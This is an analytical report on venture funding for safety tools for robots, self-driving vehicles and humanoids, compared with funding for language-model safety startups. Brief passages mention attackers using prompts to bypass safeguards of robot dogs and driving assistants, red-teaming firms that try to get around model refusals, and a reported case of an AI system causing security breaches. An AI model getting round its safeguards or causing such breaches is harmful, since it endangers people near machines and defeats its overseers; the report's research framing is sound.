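# Venture funding for the safety of robots and autonomous systems: is it keeping pace with the risks, and what moves it

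## Physical AI, safety tools and venture funding

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the material world through industrial, service and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Much of the funding for startups that build these machines comes from venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later at a far higher price. Other startups sell safety tools, which prevent, test for, detect or document the physical harm these machines can do. Whether funding for safety tools is growing as fast as the danger depends partly on which products count as safety tools and what the funding is measured against.

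Physical AI covers very different machines. A warehouse arm is bolted to the floor, draws power from the building and moves parcels from one belt to another. A robotaxi carries passengers through city traffic without a human driver. A humanoid walks on two legs, runs on a battery and needs 20 to 30 motors or more. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the price of an industrial arm at $20,000 to $150,000 and that of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000. The International Federation of Robotics counts neither drones nor self-driving cars as robots, so its robot statistics exclude them.

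### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Before a machine works near people, its buyer or a regulator usually wants evidence of functional safety, meaning that the machine will reach a safe state when a part or a program fails. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), cites a worked example for an ordinary emergency stop, which consists of a button and its wiring, a safety controller, and two heavy switches that cut the power. Each has a known rate of dangerous failure, and together the rates add up to about 7.35 failures per billion hours. That earns the highest of the five grades in ISO 13849, the international standard for safety controls on machinery. The calculation works because the system has few parts, the way each one fails has been measured, and the system always does the same thing.

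A learned controller has no such list of parts. Nobody writes the rule that links a camera image to a movement; training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the movements are right on the training examples. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), a work on heavy machinery, explains that the standards require failure-mode analysis and verified deterministic behaviour under fault, both of which are hard to supply for a black-box network. The trouble is that an engineer cannot test every image a street will produce, even if the network always gives the same answer to the same image.

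The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, describes the older approach to control systems, in which engineers define a set of safe states and guarantee that the machine stays within it under normal conditions. Such guarantees are hard to prove formally for neural networks. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, covers newer models that turn a camera view and a plain-language goal directly into movements. These models can handle more tasks than earlier ones, but their choice of action is more opaque, and they can produce movements that are physically impossible to carry out. Some machines also keep learning after they are sold, so a safety certificate describes only the version that was examined. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that this continued learning strains existing methods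 of testing and assurance.

None of this matters much if a simple certified device can always stop the machine. That is nearly true of the robot arm, which stops when its power is cut. It is less true of vehicles in traffic. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street after its software misread the situation and began to pull over, often the cautious choice, instead of staying put.

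Humanoid robots would pose another problem even if all their software were fixed programs. If someone cuts the power mid-stride, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The robot's safe state is standing still, which requires active balancing by a proprietary controller whose failure rate nobody has established.

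### Five kinds of product

Startups sell roughly five kinds of product to the makers and users of robots and autonomous systems, and only some of these are safety tools under a strict definition.

Simulation and testing products let developers try a controller on events too rare or too dangerous to stage. A robotaxi company can run its software through thousands of versions of a child stepping out between parked cars, varying the light, distance and speed. But models from a simulator often do not behave as intended outside it, a problem roboticists call the reality gap, so a clean simulated record means little until someone has checked the simulator against a test track. A product built to test controllers on rare or dangerous events is a safety tool, while a general simulator, which the same company may use mainly to train its controller, is only a safety-related tool. The safety-related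 category includes all safety tools, as well as cybersecurity for devices and the general development software that safety teams also use.

Runtime safety systems, which slow or stop a machine while it is working, count as safety tools. Ding and colleagues built one around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes along a conveyor, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which is a row of beams, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent a wireless stop signal, and software on the robot passed the command to the walking controller. The curtain reacts in 11 milliseconds, the robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to halt, and the worst case for the whole chain is about 1.1 seconds. The standard for placing such curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain has to stand at least 1.76 metres from the hazard before any further allowance,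 which is more than the short side of the workspace. The team also interrupted communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill every time. These twelve successes are a good demonstration, but far too few to establish a rate of one failure in 136 million hours.

Assurance means evidence, often checked by an outside body, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Products that help produce this evidence are also safety tools. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), on chips for self-driving vehicles, identifies three tasks for automation: compiling the table of how each component can fail and whether the system would detect it; building the safety case, a structured argument that links every safety claim to its evidence; and fault injection, in which engineers cause failures on purpose and observe the results. A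 language model can draft much of the paperwork, but the drafts may be plausible and wrong, so experts still have to review them all, which limits the labour saved. Methods for assuring learned software are newer. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) starts from AMLAS, a staged procedure for building a safety case around a machine-learning component, and addresses controllers that learn by trial and error.

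Cybersecurity tools for robots guard against people who try to make them misbehave. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which attackers used prompts to bypass the safeguards of commercially available robot dogs and driving assistants, and they list forged sensor signals as another method of attack. A typical tool would be software that makes a delivery robot reject commands from unknown senders. Such products count only as safety-related tools, because customers also buy them to protect data and keep machines running.

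Insurance is harder to classify. A policy that pays out if a mobile robot breaks a warehouse worker's leg shifts the cost of the injury to the insurer but does not by itself make the injury less likely, so a startup that only writes policies belongs in neither count. If the insurer also inspects the robots, or sets premiums using near-misses logged by a recorder it sells, that part of the business is a safety tool.

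Investors' databases do not treat safety as a separate category. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), a report from the data firm PitchBook, sorts robotics startups into eight segments, from farming to defence, and none of them is safety. Anyone who wants a total for safety funding has to pick out the companies by hand, and including or excluding one large simulation company can change the answer.

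### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pools money committed by pension funds, endowments and wealthy families. The firm that manages it spreads the money over a portfolio of startups, mostly in the fund's early years, and has about ten years to turn the shares back into cash.

Startups raise money by selling shares to investors in rounds. Pre-seed and seed rounds come when a startup has little more than a team and a prototype, and Series A, B, C and so on follow as it gains customers. The *2026 Yearbook* (2026) from NVCA, the US venture industry's trade association, gives the median value of American startups just before each round in 2025.

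| Round | Median value before the new money, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $8.3 million |
| Seed | $16.0 million |
| Series A | $49.0 million |
| Series B | $145.0 million |
| Series C | $316.3 million |
| Series D and later | $856.5 million |

At the median, an investor who puts $4 million into a seed round owns a fifth of the company. If the startup then sells a fifth of the company in each of four later rounds and the investor buys no more, the holding shrinks to about 8.2 percent. Suppose the investor is a $100 million fund whose backers hope for $300 million. If the startup sells for $100 million, the fund receives $8.2 million, which is twice what it invested but less than 3 percent of its target. If the startup sells for $4 billion, the fund receives $328 million and meets its target even if every other investment fails. A firm that makes a sound safety sensor and sells itself to an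 industrial supplier for $100 million may therefore please its founders and customers and still be a poor venture investment.

Venture returns are concentrated in a few companies. Ten of the 49 venture-backed companies that went public in 2025 accounted for roughly 76 percent of the value, according to NVCA. Investors do not seem able to spot the winners in advance. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) used data on 26,522 startups to compare each investor's portfolio with random draws from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios held no more big successes than the random ones. The measure is crude, because success meant that a startup's next round was larger than its last, and a startup with no new round within three years scored zero even if it was supporting itself on revenue. The comparison also holds the industry fixed,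 so it doesn't test whether choosing the right industry improves results, which is the choice that matters for safety tools. An investor who cannot pick winners within a field has good reason to prefer fields where a winner could be very large.

Startups in the same field also tend to succeed or fail together, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) tries to model this dependence. Safety-tool startups, for example, could all depend on a rule that makes certification compulsory. A fund that invested in five of them would then have little diversification.

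Investors also have limited time to reach an exit, the sale or stock-market listing that gives them their money back. NVCA found a median of 7.85 years between a company's first venture round and its listing. At that pace, a fund that invested in a first round in its third year would still be waiting after its tenth. Acquisitions come sooner, after a median of about five years, but usually at lower prices. In robotics, exits of any kind have been small relative to the sums invested.

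The investors described so far are financial investors, who want only a return. A strategic investor is an operating company that invests partly to help its own business, such as a chip maker that wants robots to run on its chips or a retailer that wants a safer warehouse. It can accept a modest return if the product is useful to it, which makes it a natural backer for a safety company with a limited market. But its competitors may hesitate to buy from a company it partly owns. NVCA reports that non-traditional investors, including corporations, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, took part in about 30 percent of American deals in 2025, and that those deals accounted for 83 percent of the money invested.

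### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

The simplest measure is the share of physical AI funding that goes to safety. One very large round for a humanoid robot maker can halve that share even if no new robots have been put to work.

Another measure is safety funding divided by exposure, the amount of contact between machines and people, counted in miles driven, hours worked or machines installed. This accounts for how much the machines are used, but it counts an hour beside a slow floor-cleaning robot the same as an hour beside a fast steel arm.

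The most direct measure of whether safety funding is keeping pace with risk is safety funding divided by expected harm, which is exposure times the rate of harm times the cost of each harm. An invented example shows how much this ratio can diverge from the amount of safety funding and from its share of total funding. In both versions of the example, safety funding doubles in the second year, total funding triples and an injury still costs $100,000 on average. In one version the robots move into busier places and hurt people more often, while in the other they spread widely and become much safer.

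| | Year 1 | Year 2, riskier robots | Year 2, safer robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total physical-AI funding | $1,000 million | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
| Safety funding | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Exposure (robot hours near people) | 10 million | 15 million | 40 million |
| Injuries per million hours | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm | $2 million | $6 million | $2 million |
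| Safety share of total funding | 1.0% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Safety funding per hour | $1.00 | $1.33 | $0.50 |
| Safety funding per dollar of expected harm | $5.00 | $3.33 | $10.00 |

The safety share falls by a third in both versions. Funding per hour rises with the riskier robots and halves with the safer ones, while funding per dollar of harm falls with the riskier robots and rises with the safer ones. The two years could not be told apart from the deal records alone.

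Expected harm is also the hardest of the three denominators to estimate. The injury rate has to come from accident reports, which may be incomplete, and past data include almost no rare disasters, such as the hijacking of a fleet of delivery robots. The measure is also partly circular, because safety tools that work reduce injuries and so raise the ratio. Each ratio can show whether funding is growing faster or slower than its denominator, but not how much should be spent.

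### Safety spending outside venture capital

Venture deals account for only part of the spending on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. Manufacturers also employ their own safety engineers, whose salaries don't appear in lists of funding rounds. One such engineer, Robert Gruendel, formerly of the humanoid maker Figure AI, has alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Manufacturers may also bundle safety functions, selling them as part of the robot, chip or software platform instead of as a separate product.

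Established suppliers also provide safety technology. Ding and colleagues built the certified part of their system from products sold by Siemens and SICK, a German sensor maker, and needed no startup for it. Testing and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV companies earn their income from fees. Governments fund research through grants, often on the problems furthest from a product, such as proving properties of neural networks. Yang and colleagues point out that functional safety certification has no counterpart in the governance of purely digital AI. This complicates any comparison with language-model safety, because in robotics an old industry was already doing part of the safety work before startups arrived.

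Safety tools' share of physical-AI funding can also fall while spending on safety rises. If a humanoid robot maker raises a large Series C and uses part of it to hire fifty safety engineers, the whole round counts as physical-AI funding and none of it counts as funding for safety tools.

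## Deal records for robots, vehicles and their safety tools

Robotics startups raised about $27.6 billion from venture investors in 1,009 deals in 2025, twice the 2024 total, according to PitchBook analyst Javaheri. None of Javaheri's eight market segments is for safety. Other totals for 2025 range from $1.46 billion to about $35 billion. The known rounds for safety tools add up to a few tens of millions of dollars, so their share depends heavily on which total one uses and which companies one counts.

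### Why the totals differ

F-Prime, an American venture firm that invests in robotics, uses the same PitchBook database but gets a very different series. Its *State of Robotics* covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel, and includes self-driving cars and trucks.

| Year | PitchBook, worldwide | Deals (PitchBook) | F-Prime, three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.2 billion | 542 | |
| 2020 | $4.7 billion | 614 | |
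| 2021 | $13.3 billion | 907 | $18.9 billion |
| 2022 | $9.9 billion | 866 | $13.0 billion |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 846 | $8.5 billion |
| 2024 | $13.7 billion | 851 | $19.9 billion |
| 2025 | $27.7 billion | 1,009 | $20.4 billion |

F-Prime's total for 2024 is $6.2 billion higher than PitchBook's, even though F-Prime covers less of the world. The difference almost certainly comes from robotaxis and self-driving trucks, which raised $8.4 billion that year by F-Prime's count, including $5.6 billion in one round for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. None of PitchBook's segments is for cars on public roads, and without robotaxis and self-driving trucks F-Prime's total falls to $11.5 billion, below PitchBook's.

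The same choice changes the growth rate. PitchBook's total rose 102 percent in 2025, while F-Prime's rose less than 3 percent because self-driving companies were spending money they already had and raised only $0.9 billion. Without those companies, F-Prime's total rose about 70 percent.

The other large difference is that F-Prime leaves out China, while PitchBook includes Chinese companies such as the robot maker GalBot, which raised $300 million in December 2025. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026), citing the Chinese investment data provider ITJuzi, reports that startups developing AI-powered robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. The number of deals more than doubled to 322. The average deal was about $43 million. Yicai attributes the surge to progress in language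 models, government support and the hope that leading companies will soon list on a stock exchange.

Robotics and physical AI companies worldwide raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data reported in HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る*, a Japanese summary of a Business Insider article. A few companies raised a large part of the money. The weapons maker Anduril raised $5 billion; Saronic, which builds autonomous ships, raised $1.75 billion; and the robot software developers Skild AI and Physical Intelligence raised $1.4 billion and about $1 billion, respectively.

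Crunchbase, another deal database, puts physical AI funding at $47.4 billion for the first half of 2026. This figure comes indirectly, from AsiaAI.FYI's *Physical AI's $47.4B Surge* (2026), which summarises an article in the Taiwanese outlet TechOrange. Crunchbase's category covers robotics, autonomous vehicles, aerospace and industrial automation, so it includes Waymo's latest round of $16 billion. Without that round, the total is $31.4 billion, close to PitchBook's figure, though the two databases surely differ on many smaller companies. ION Analytics, using data from the deal-tracking service Mergermarket, counted $24.2 billion for North America in the first quarter alone. Its total includes acquisitions as well as funding, and Waymo again accounts for about two-thirds of it.

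Crunchbase's growth rate may also depend heavily on one deal. AsiaAI.FYI reports an 80 percent rise on the first half of 2025, which implies about $26 billion for that half, but its chart shows only $12 billion for the second half. Meta's investment of about $14 billion in Scale AI in June 2025 may account for the drop. Scale AI mainly prepares training data for AI developers, but *Physical AI: Shaping the Market of the New Possible* (Mind the Bridge, 2025), a report produced with Crunchbase, counted the investment as physical AI, along with a round for the brain-implant company Neuralink. If Crunchbase's figure for the first half of 2025 still includes the Meta deal, removing it would turn the 80 percent rise into nearly a quadrupling.

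Smaller counts vary even more. Keay (2026), who tracks robotics rounds monthly in a newsletter, found 127 rounds worth $2.74 billion in December 2025 and about $35 billion over the year. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the robotics market?* (2026) counts far fewer companies and finds $1.46 billion in 26 deals. IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025* (2025) covers more than 17,500 companies over nearly two decades and divides them by market, from logistics to healthcare and farming. Shehadi, Keay and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 Global Robotics Industry Funding Report*, found that investment has risen for a decade and is now accelerating. The analysts all find growth, but they define the market differently.

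Totals for recent periods also tend to rise after publication. PitchBook's 2025 figure rose from $27.6 billion in March 2026 to $28.7 billion by the summer. F-Prime's rose from $20.4 billion to $22.1 billion, according to *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the firm's newer report. Some of the increase probably comes from rounds that surface late, and some from companies that analysts later add to the category.

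### Where the money went

Defence and security robotics was the largest category in PitchBook's 2025 total. Javaheri puts it at $8 billion, up 139 percent from 2024, with $6.2 billion of that going to drones. Industrial robotics raised $5.9 billion, up 70 percent, and consumer robotics raised $5.3 billion. Funding for logistics and warehousing, where many mobile robots work beside people, fell 28.5 percent to $1.2 billion. Startups that sell safety sensors to makers of warehouse robots therefore had customers with less new funding than the year before.

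Funding grew fastest for humanoids and the general-purpose AI models that control robots, from $0.3 billion in 2023 to $2.0 billion in 2024 and $6.1 billion in 2025, according to F-Prime. This category includes walking robots, which cannot be stopped safely by cutting the power. Funding for "enabling systems", the F-Prime category closest to safety tools, fell from $2.2 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2025. The category covers sensors, lidar (laser ranging), drones and components for robots and vehicles. The fall is only weak evidence about safety suppliers, because the category is much wider than safety and 2021 was an exceptional year for lidar makers.

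Most of the growth came from bigger rounds. PitchBook's deal count rose 18.6 percent in 2025, while the average deal grew from about $16 million to $27 million. F-Prime breaks funding down by round size, leaving out rounds under $2.5 million. Between 2023 and 2025, funding in rounds above $150 million rose from $3.6 billion (10 rounds) to $13.5 billion (29 rounds). Funding in rounds of $50 million to $150 million roughly doubled, from $2.0 billion to $4.1 billion, while funding in rounds of $15 million to $50 million rose only slightly, from $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. Rounds of $2.5 million to $15 million brought in between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion each year from 2021 to 2025.

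The rounds that safety-tool startups have raised fall almost entirely in the two flat bands. Much of this pattern is common to venture capital as a whole and also affects small robotics companies outside safety, such as those selling farm robots, so it is weak evidence that robotics investors are neglecting safety in particular. Axios (2026), using PitchBook and NVCA data, reports that American companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and that over 81 percent of it came in deals of $100 million or more. Faisal cites F-Prime's figure for robotics, which is roughly four dollars in five.

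### Rounds for safety tools

PitchBook has no safety segment, and choosing categories by name gives misleading results. Javaheri reports $681 million for hazardous-environment robots in 2025, up nearly 128 percent, and says demand comes partly from industries that want to improve safety. These robots work in mines and energy plants in place of people. They may well prevent injuries, but they are physical AI rather than safety tools because they aren't meant to stop robots from hurting people. Counting them as safety tools would give safety 2.5 percent of the total, about thirty times the share that the known safety rounds support. The "Defence and security" category doesn't identify safety funding either, because security there means patrols and weapons.

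Sellers of safety tools could fall under either of two PitchBook robotics segments, hardware and components ($1.5 billion) or software and AI ($3.4 billion). Platforms that make robots autonomous received $2.5 billion of the software money. That leaves $2.4 billion across both segments, or 8.7 percent of the total, as a generous upper limit on funding for safety tools, since some of that money clearly went to other products. The limit doesn't cover companies that PitchBook files outside robotics.

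The table lists the main rounds relevant to the count from 2025 to September 2026. Most amounts are the companies' announced figures, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Company and product | Year | Amount | Stage | Lead investor | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORT Robotics: wireless stops and safety controls | 2025 | $18.9 million | – | – | Safety tool |
| Antioch: simulated testing of robots | 2025 | $4.25 million | Pre-seed | A* and Category Ventures | Safety tool |
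| Algorized: software that detects people near machines | 2026 | $13 million | Series A | Run Ventures | Safety tool |
| Exein: security software inside connected devices | 2025 | €170 million, part of it debt | Series C and later financing | Balderton Capital (Series C) | Safety-related |
| Exein | 2026 | $270 million | – | – | Safety-related |
| Applied Intuition: simulation and software for vehicles | 2025 | $600 million | Series F | BlackRock and Kleiner Perkins | Disputed |

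Exein, a company in Rome, shows how much the narrow and broad counts differ. PitchBook's *Robotics & Physical AI*, a page of news and research on the sector, reports that Exein's 2026 raise valued it at $1.7 billion and describes its product as security for physical AI. That raise alone is more than seven times the combined total for the three safety-tool companies in the table. But device security is only safety-related, and PitchBook files the article under cybersecurity.

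The same page has news of Boop, a robot-insurance startup from the founder of the meal-replacement company Soylent. If Boop only writes policies, it belongs in neither count. PitchBook's analysts have begun to look at suppliers as a group, and an October 2026 note examines companies that sell data and tools for robot learning. That category still covers tools that make robots capable, so it would include a safety tool only incidentally.

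### Safety's share of the 2025 total

FORT and Antioch together raised $23.15 million in 2025. That is 0.08 percent of the $27.6 billion invested in robots, or about 84 cents for every $1,000. Even this narrow count includes Antioch on the assumption that developers use its simulator mainly to find failures. Without Antioch, the share is 0.07 percent.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of $27.6 billion |
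|---|---|---|
| FORT alone | $18.9 million | 0.07% |
| FORT and Antioch | $23.15 million | 0.08% |
| The same, plus Exein | about $223 million | 0.8% |
| The same, plus Exein and Applied Intuition | about $823 million | 3.0% |

The third row converts Exein's €170 million to about $200 million. Some of that was debt, which isn't usually counted as venture funding, so the true figure is somewhat lower. PitchBook probably also excludes Exein from its robotics total. Adding the company to both the numerator and the denominator changes the ratio very little, because $200 million is small beside $27.6 billion.

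Applied Intuition is the hardest company to classify. It began with simulation software for testing self-driving cars and now also sells vehicle operating software, autonomy systems and defence products. Robots & Startups' *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A* quotes the data firm CB Insights, which lists Applied Intuition among the top robotics rounds of 2025 under autonomous driving, beside the Chinese delivery-vehicle maker Neolix. CB Insights thus counts it as a builder of self-driving technology, but an engineer preparing a safety case may rely on it for test evidence.

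Nobody outside the company can say how much of the $600 million will go to testing products. The deal also included a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees and earlier shareholders, so part of the money did not go to the company. If a tenth of the round counts as safety funding, the narrow share rises from 0.08 to 0.30 percent, and if a quarter counts, it rises to 0.63 percent. This uncertain fraction affects the narrow share more than everything known about FORT, Antioch and Algorized.

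The denominator matters nearly as much. FORT and Antioch's $23.15 million is 0.07 percent of Keay's $35 billion, 0.11 percent of F-Prime's $20.4 billion and 1.6 percent of New Market Pitch's $1.46 billion. Perhaps the fairest comparison is with startups of similar size. Rounds between $2.5 million and $50 million brought in about $3 billion in F-Prime's regions in 2025, and FORT and Antioch account for roughly 0.8 percent of that, about ten times the share in the table.

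These narrow figures are all minimums, because the list of rounds is incomplete. Safety tools would have needed $276 million to reach 1 percent of PitchBook's 2025 total, so the list would have to be missing $253 million, or about thirteen rounds the size of FORT's. A list compiled by hand could miss several such rounds in a year with more than a thousand deals, especially in China, where none of the companies in the table is based. Missing all thirteen seems unlikely but not impossible. For a 10 percent share, the list would have to be missing about 145 rounds of that size, which together would exceed all the money PitchBook records outside autonomy platforms in the two segments where such companies belong.

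### Growth in 2026

A single year's share shows little about whether safety funding is keeping pace, so we compare 2025 with 2026 using the same denominator. According to Faisal, F-Prime's newer report gives totals of $22.1 billion for 2025 and $50.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, with $60.7 billion projected for the full year. These totals very likely cover only the Americas, Europe and Israel, although Faisal calls them global, because the figures for 2022 to 2024 are identical to those in F-Prime's earlier series for those regions.

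| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| F-Prime total | $22.1 billion | $50.7 billion |
| Safety tools in the list | $23.15 million | $13 million |
| Share | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Safety tools and Exein | about $223 million | $283 million |
| Share | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Both shares fell. The broad amount grew by about 27 percent while the total more than doubled. The narrow amount shrank, but it covers only three companies. FORT raised money in 2025 and had no need to do so again a few months later. Startups commonly go a year or more between rounds, so an amount based on so few companies will swing from year to year whatever investors think of safety. If the records missed a single round of FORT's size, including it would double the narrow share for 2026, to 0.06 percent.

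Waymo's $16 billion inflates the 2026 total, which is $34.7 billion without it. Excluding Waymo, the broad share is 0.8 percent and the narrow share is 0.04 percent. Both shares are still below their 2025 levels, so Waymo alone doesn't explain the fall. Even with Waymo excluded, safety-tool startups would have had to raise about $36 million in nine months to keep the narrow share steady, nearly three times what Algorized raised.

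The known companies' share has therefore fallen, but that is weak evidence of a trend among all such companies. A better test would follow the same kind of company over five or six years and count deals as well as dollars, because one large round can't distort a count of deals. PitchBook's deal count has risen from 907 to 1,009 since 2021, much more slowly than its dollar total. A modest rise in the number of safety rounds could match that growth in deals even while their share of the money kept falling.

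### Exits

Javaheri reports that investors put $27.6 billion into robotics in 2025, while the year's 21 exits had a combined value of $156.6 million, a little over half a cent for each dollar invested. The comparison is rough because companies that exited in 2025 raised their money in earlier years, and the exit total includes only prices that buyers disclosed. Still, a fund that needs $300 million back would get only about half of that from the recorded value of all 21 exits.

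Javaheri's figures conflict. In his text, 20 of the 21 exits are acquisitions, but his summary table shows 14 public listings, two acquisitions and five buyouts. For the fourth quarter, the table shows six public listings, while that quarter's deal list has six acquisitions and one listing. The table's row labels are probably in the wrong order, but correcting them would still not make the annual numbers match the text. He also gives both three and five as the number of exits in 2024. The finding that exits were few and mostly small is robust, but claims about their type need checking against the individual deals.

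F-Prime says in its opening summary that exits "are ramping up", with six acquisitions above $250 million and nine new public robotics companies worth at least $500 million in 2024 and 2025, but later calls the lack of exits over the last two years "an industry headwind". Geography partly explains the discrepancy. F-Prime lists eleven public robotics companies from China and eleven from the Americas, Europe and Israel, but seven of the nine that went public in 2024 and 2025 are Chinese. Its count of Western exits above $25 million peaked at 25 in 2021, when many robotics companies went public by merging with shell companies that already had a stock-market listing.

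The six large acquisitions came to about $6.8 billion. Four of the acquired companies were in defence, and the other two were in security and food. The three acquisitions that closed in 2025 were worth $5.6 billion, about 36 times PitchBook's exit total of $156.6 million for the year, so F-Prime and PitchBook must be counting different companies as well as recording different prices. F-Prime lists no acquisition of a safety-tool company at this size, and none of the seven fourth-quarter exits that Javaheri names appears to involve such a company.

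Robotics investors have done much better on paper. F-Prime puts the combined value of private robotics companies worth over $1 billion at $233 billion at the end of 2025, up from $124 billion a year earlier. Investors turn those gains into cash only when someone buys their shares, and larger buyers began to appear in 2026. PitchBook reports that the humanoid maker Agility Robotics agreed to go public through a merger valuing it at $2.5 billion, and that the chip maker AMD made an $8.2 billion deal for World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space. Neither Agility nor World Labs sells safety tools. Investors would have more reason to fund safety startups if companies that supply robot makers sold at similar prices, but the deal records contain no such sale yet.

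F-Prime's list of 2025 shutdowns includes several farm-robot companies, a warehouse-robot company, General Motors' robotaxi programme and a lidar maker that filed for bankruptcy protection. Lidar is one of the sensors that robots and vehicles use to detect people. Lidar makers have raised large sums and sold to many kinds of customer, but selling widely didn't keep this one out of bankruptcy.

### What deal records leave out

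Funding databases depend on what companies and investors choose to disclose. Of the ten largest seed rounds that Javaheri lists for the fourth quarter of 2025, seven have no valuation and three have no named lead investor. Smaller rounds get less publicity and are easier to miss. F-Prime's analysis by size excludes rounds below $2.5 million. A startup with NVCA's median pre-seed value of $8.3 million that sells a fifth of its shares raises about $2.1 million, so the typical first round for a safety-tool company would not appear in that analysis.

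Mislabeled companies are another source of error. Javaheri's list puts Generative Bionics, an Italian developer of humanoid robots, under uncrewed aerial systems. This hardly affects a total of $27.6 billion, but misclassifying Exein or Applied Intuition would change the safety share severalfold. Companies also choose how to describe themselves. When investors are funding physical AI, a firm that once sold security for routers and cameras has good reason to mention robots, and a robot maker may describe its ordinary collision avoidance as a safety platform.

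Deal records also miss money that never passes through a funding round. F-Prime includes Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that sells shares to outside investors, but leaves General Motors' subsidiary Cruise out of its 2024 figures. F-Prime expects Tesla's Optimus and Hyundai's Atlas to be among the humanoids that enter production, and their parent companies can pay for them without a venture round. The total for physical AI leaves out the cost of building such machines and whatever the same companies spend on making them safe. The 0.08 percent is therefore a ratio of two incomplete totals. It measures how venture investors divided their money between startups that build machines and startups that sell safety for them, not the share of the industry's spending that goes to safety.

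## Deal records and grants for language-model safety

Startups that sell safety products for language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, raised roughly $850 million in 2025. FORT and Antioch, the two robot-safety companies with known rounds that year, raised $23 million. But much of the $850 million went to companies that protect corporate data and software, and the startups that mainly examine or attack the models themselves raised about $186 million. The gap between language-model safety and robot safety is smaller still when each amount is taken as a share of what the builders of those systems raised, and on one count robot safety's share is larger.

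### What companies sell as safety

Interpretability companies study the numbers inside a trained model to find out why it behaves as it does. Evaluation companies give a model tasks and score the results. Red-teaming companies attack a model, for example with prompts meant to get around its refusals. Agent-security companies watch and restrict agents, which are language models that can act on their own in a customer's email, databases or code. Vero Security, which polices the AI tools and agents that a firm's staff use, raised an $11 million seed round in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*).

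Banks buy agent security for much the same reason they buy firewalls. This report counts device cybersecurity for robots only as safety-related, and applying the same rule to language models gives two counts. The narrow count covers interpretability and red-teaming, and the broad count adds everything else, including agent security. The boundary is blurred because red-teamers also look for data leaks.

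Both counts leave out the laboratories that build the models. Anthropic describes itself as a safety company, but it spends its investors' money on training and running models as well as on safety research. It raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), based on Crunchbase data. That is 77 times the broad count for all of 2025.

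Both counts also exclude companies that use AI to defend against hackers, since they don't make AI systems safer. Two of them raised enough to distort any total that included them. Tenex raised $250 million (Bloomberg Law, *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools*, 2026), and Armadin raised $255.5 million (Reuters, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026).

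### The large rounds of 2025 and 2026

Goodfire is an interpretability company. Menlo Ventures led its $50 million Series A in April 2025, less than a year after it was founded, and Anthropic took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. B Capital led a $150 million Series B in February 2026 that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company's Series B announcement, describes two uses for its product: controlling how a model behaves and extracting scientific knowledge from models. For the first, the company reports that its methods halved one language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. For the second, Goodfire studied a biological model built by Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Investors may have backed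 either use, so some of the $150 million may not be safety funding. Counting Applied Intuition's funding in the vehicle total raises the same problem.

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026, which would have given the startup's investors a very large exit. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. A Chinese summary of that reporting, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that an OpenAI executive proposed a price above $5 billion, more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The companies reached no deal because Goodfire's managers expected to create more value by staying independent and selling to several AI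 developers. Goodfire has since agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI to monitor models during training. Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire's Series A, 2 percent of the round, and its name was probably more useful than the money.

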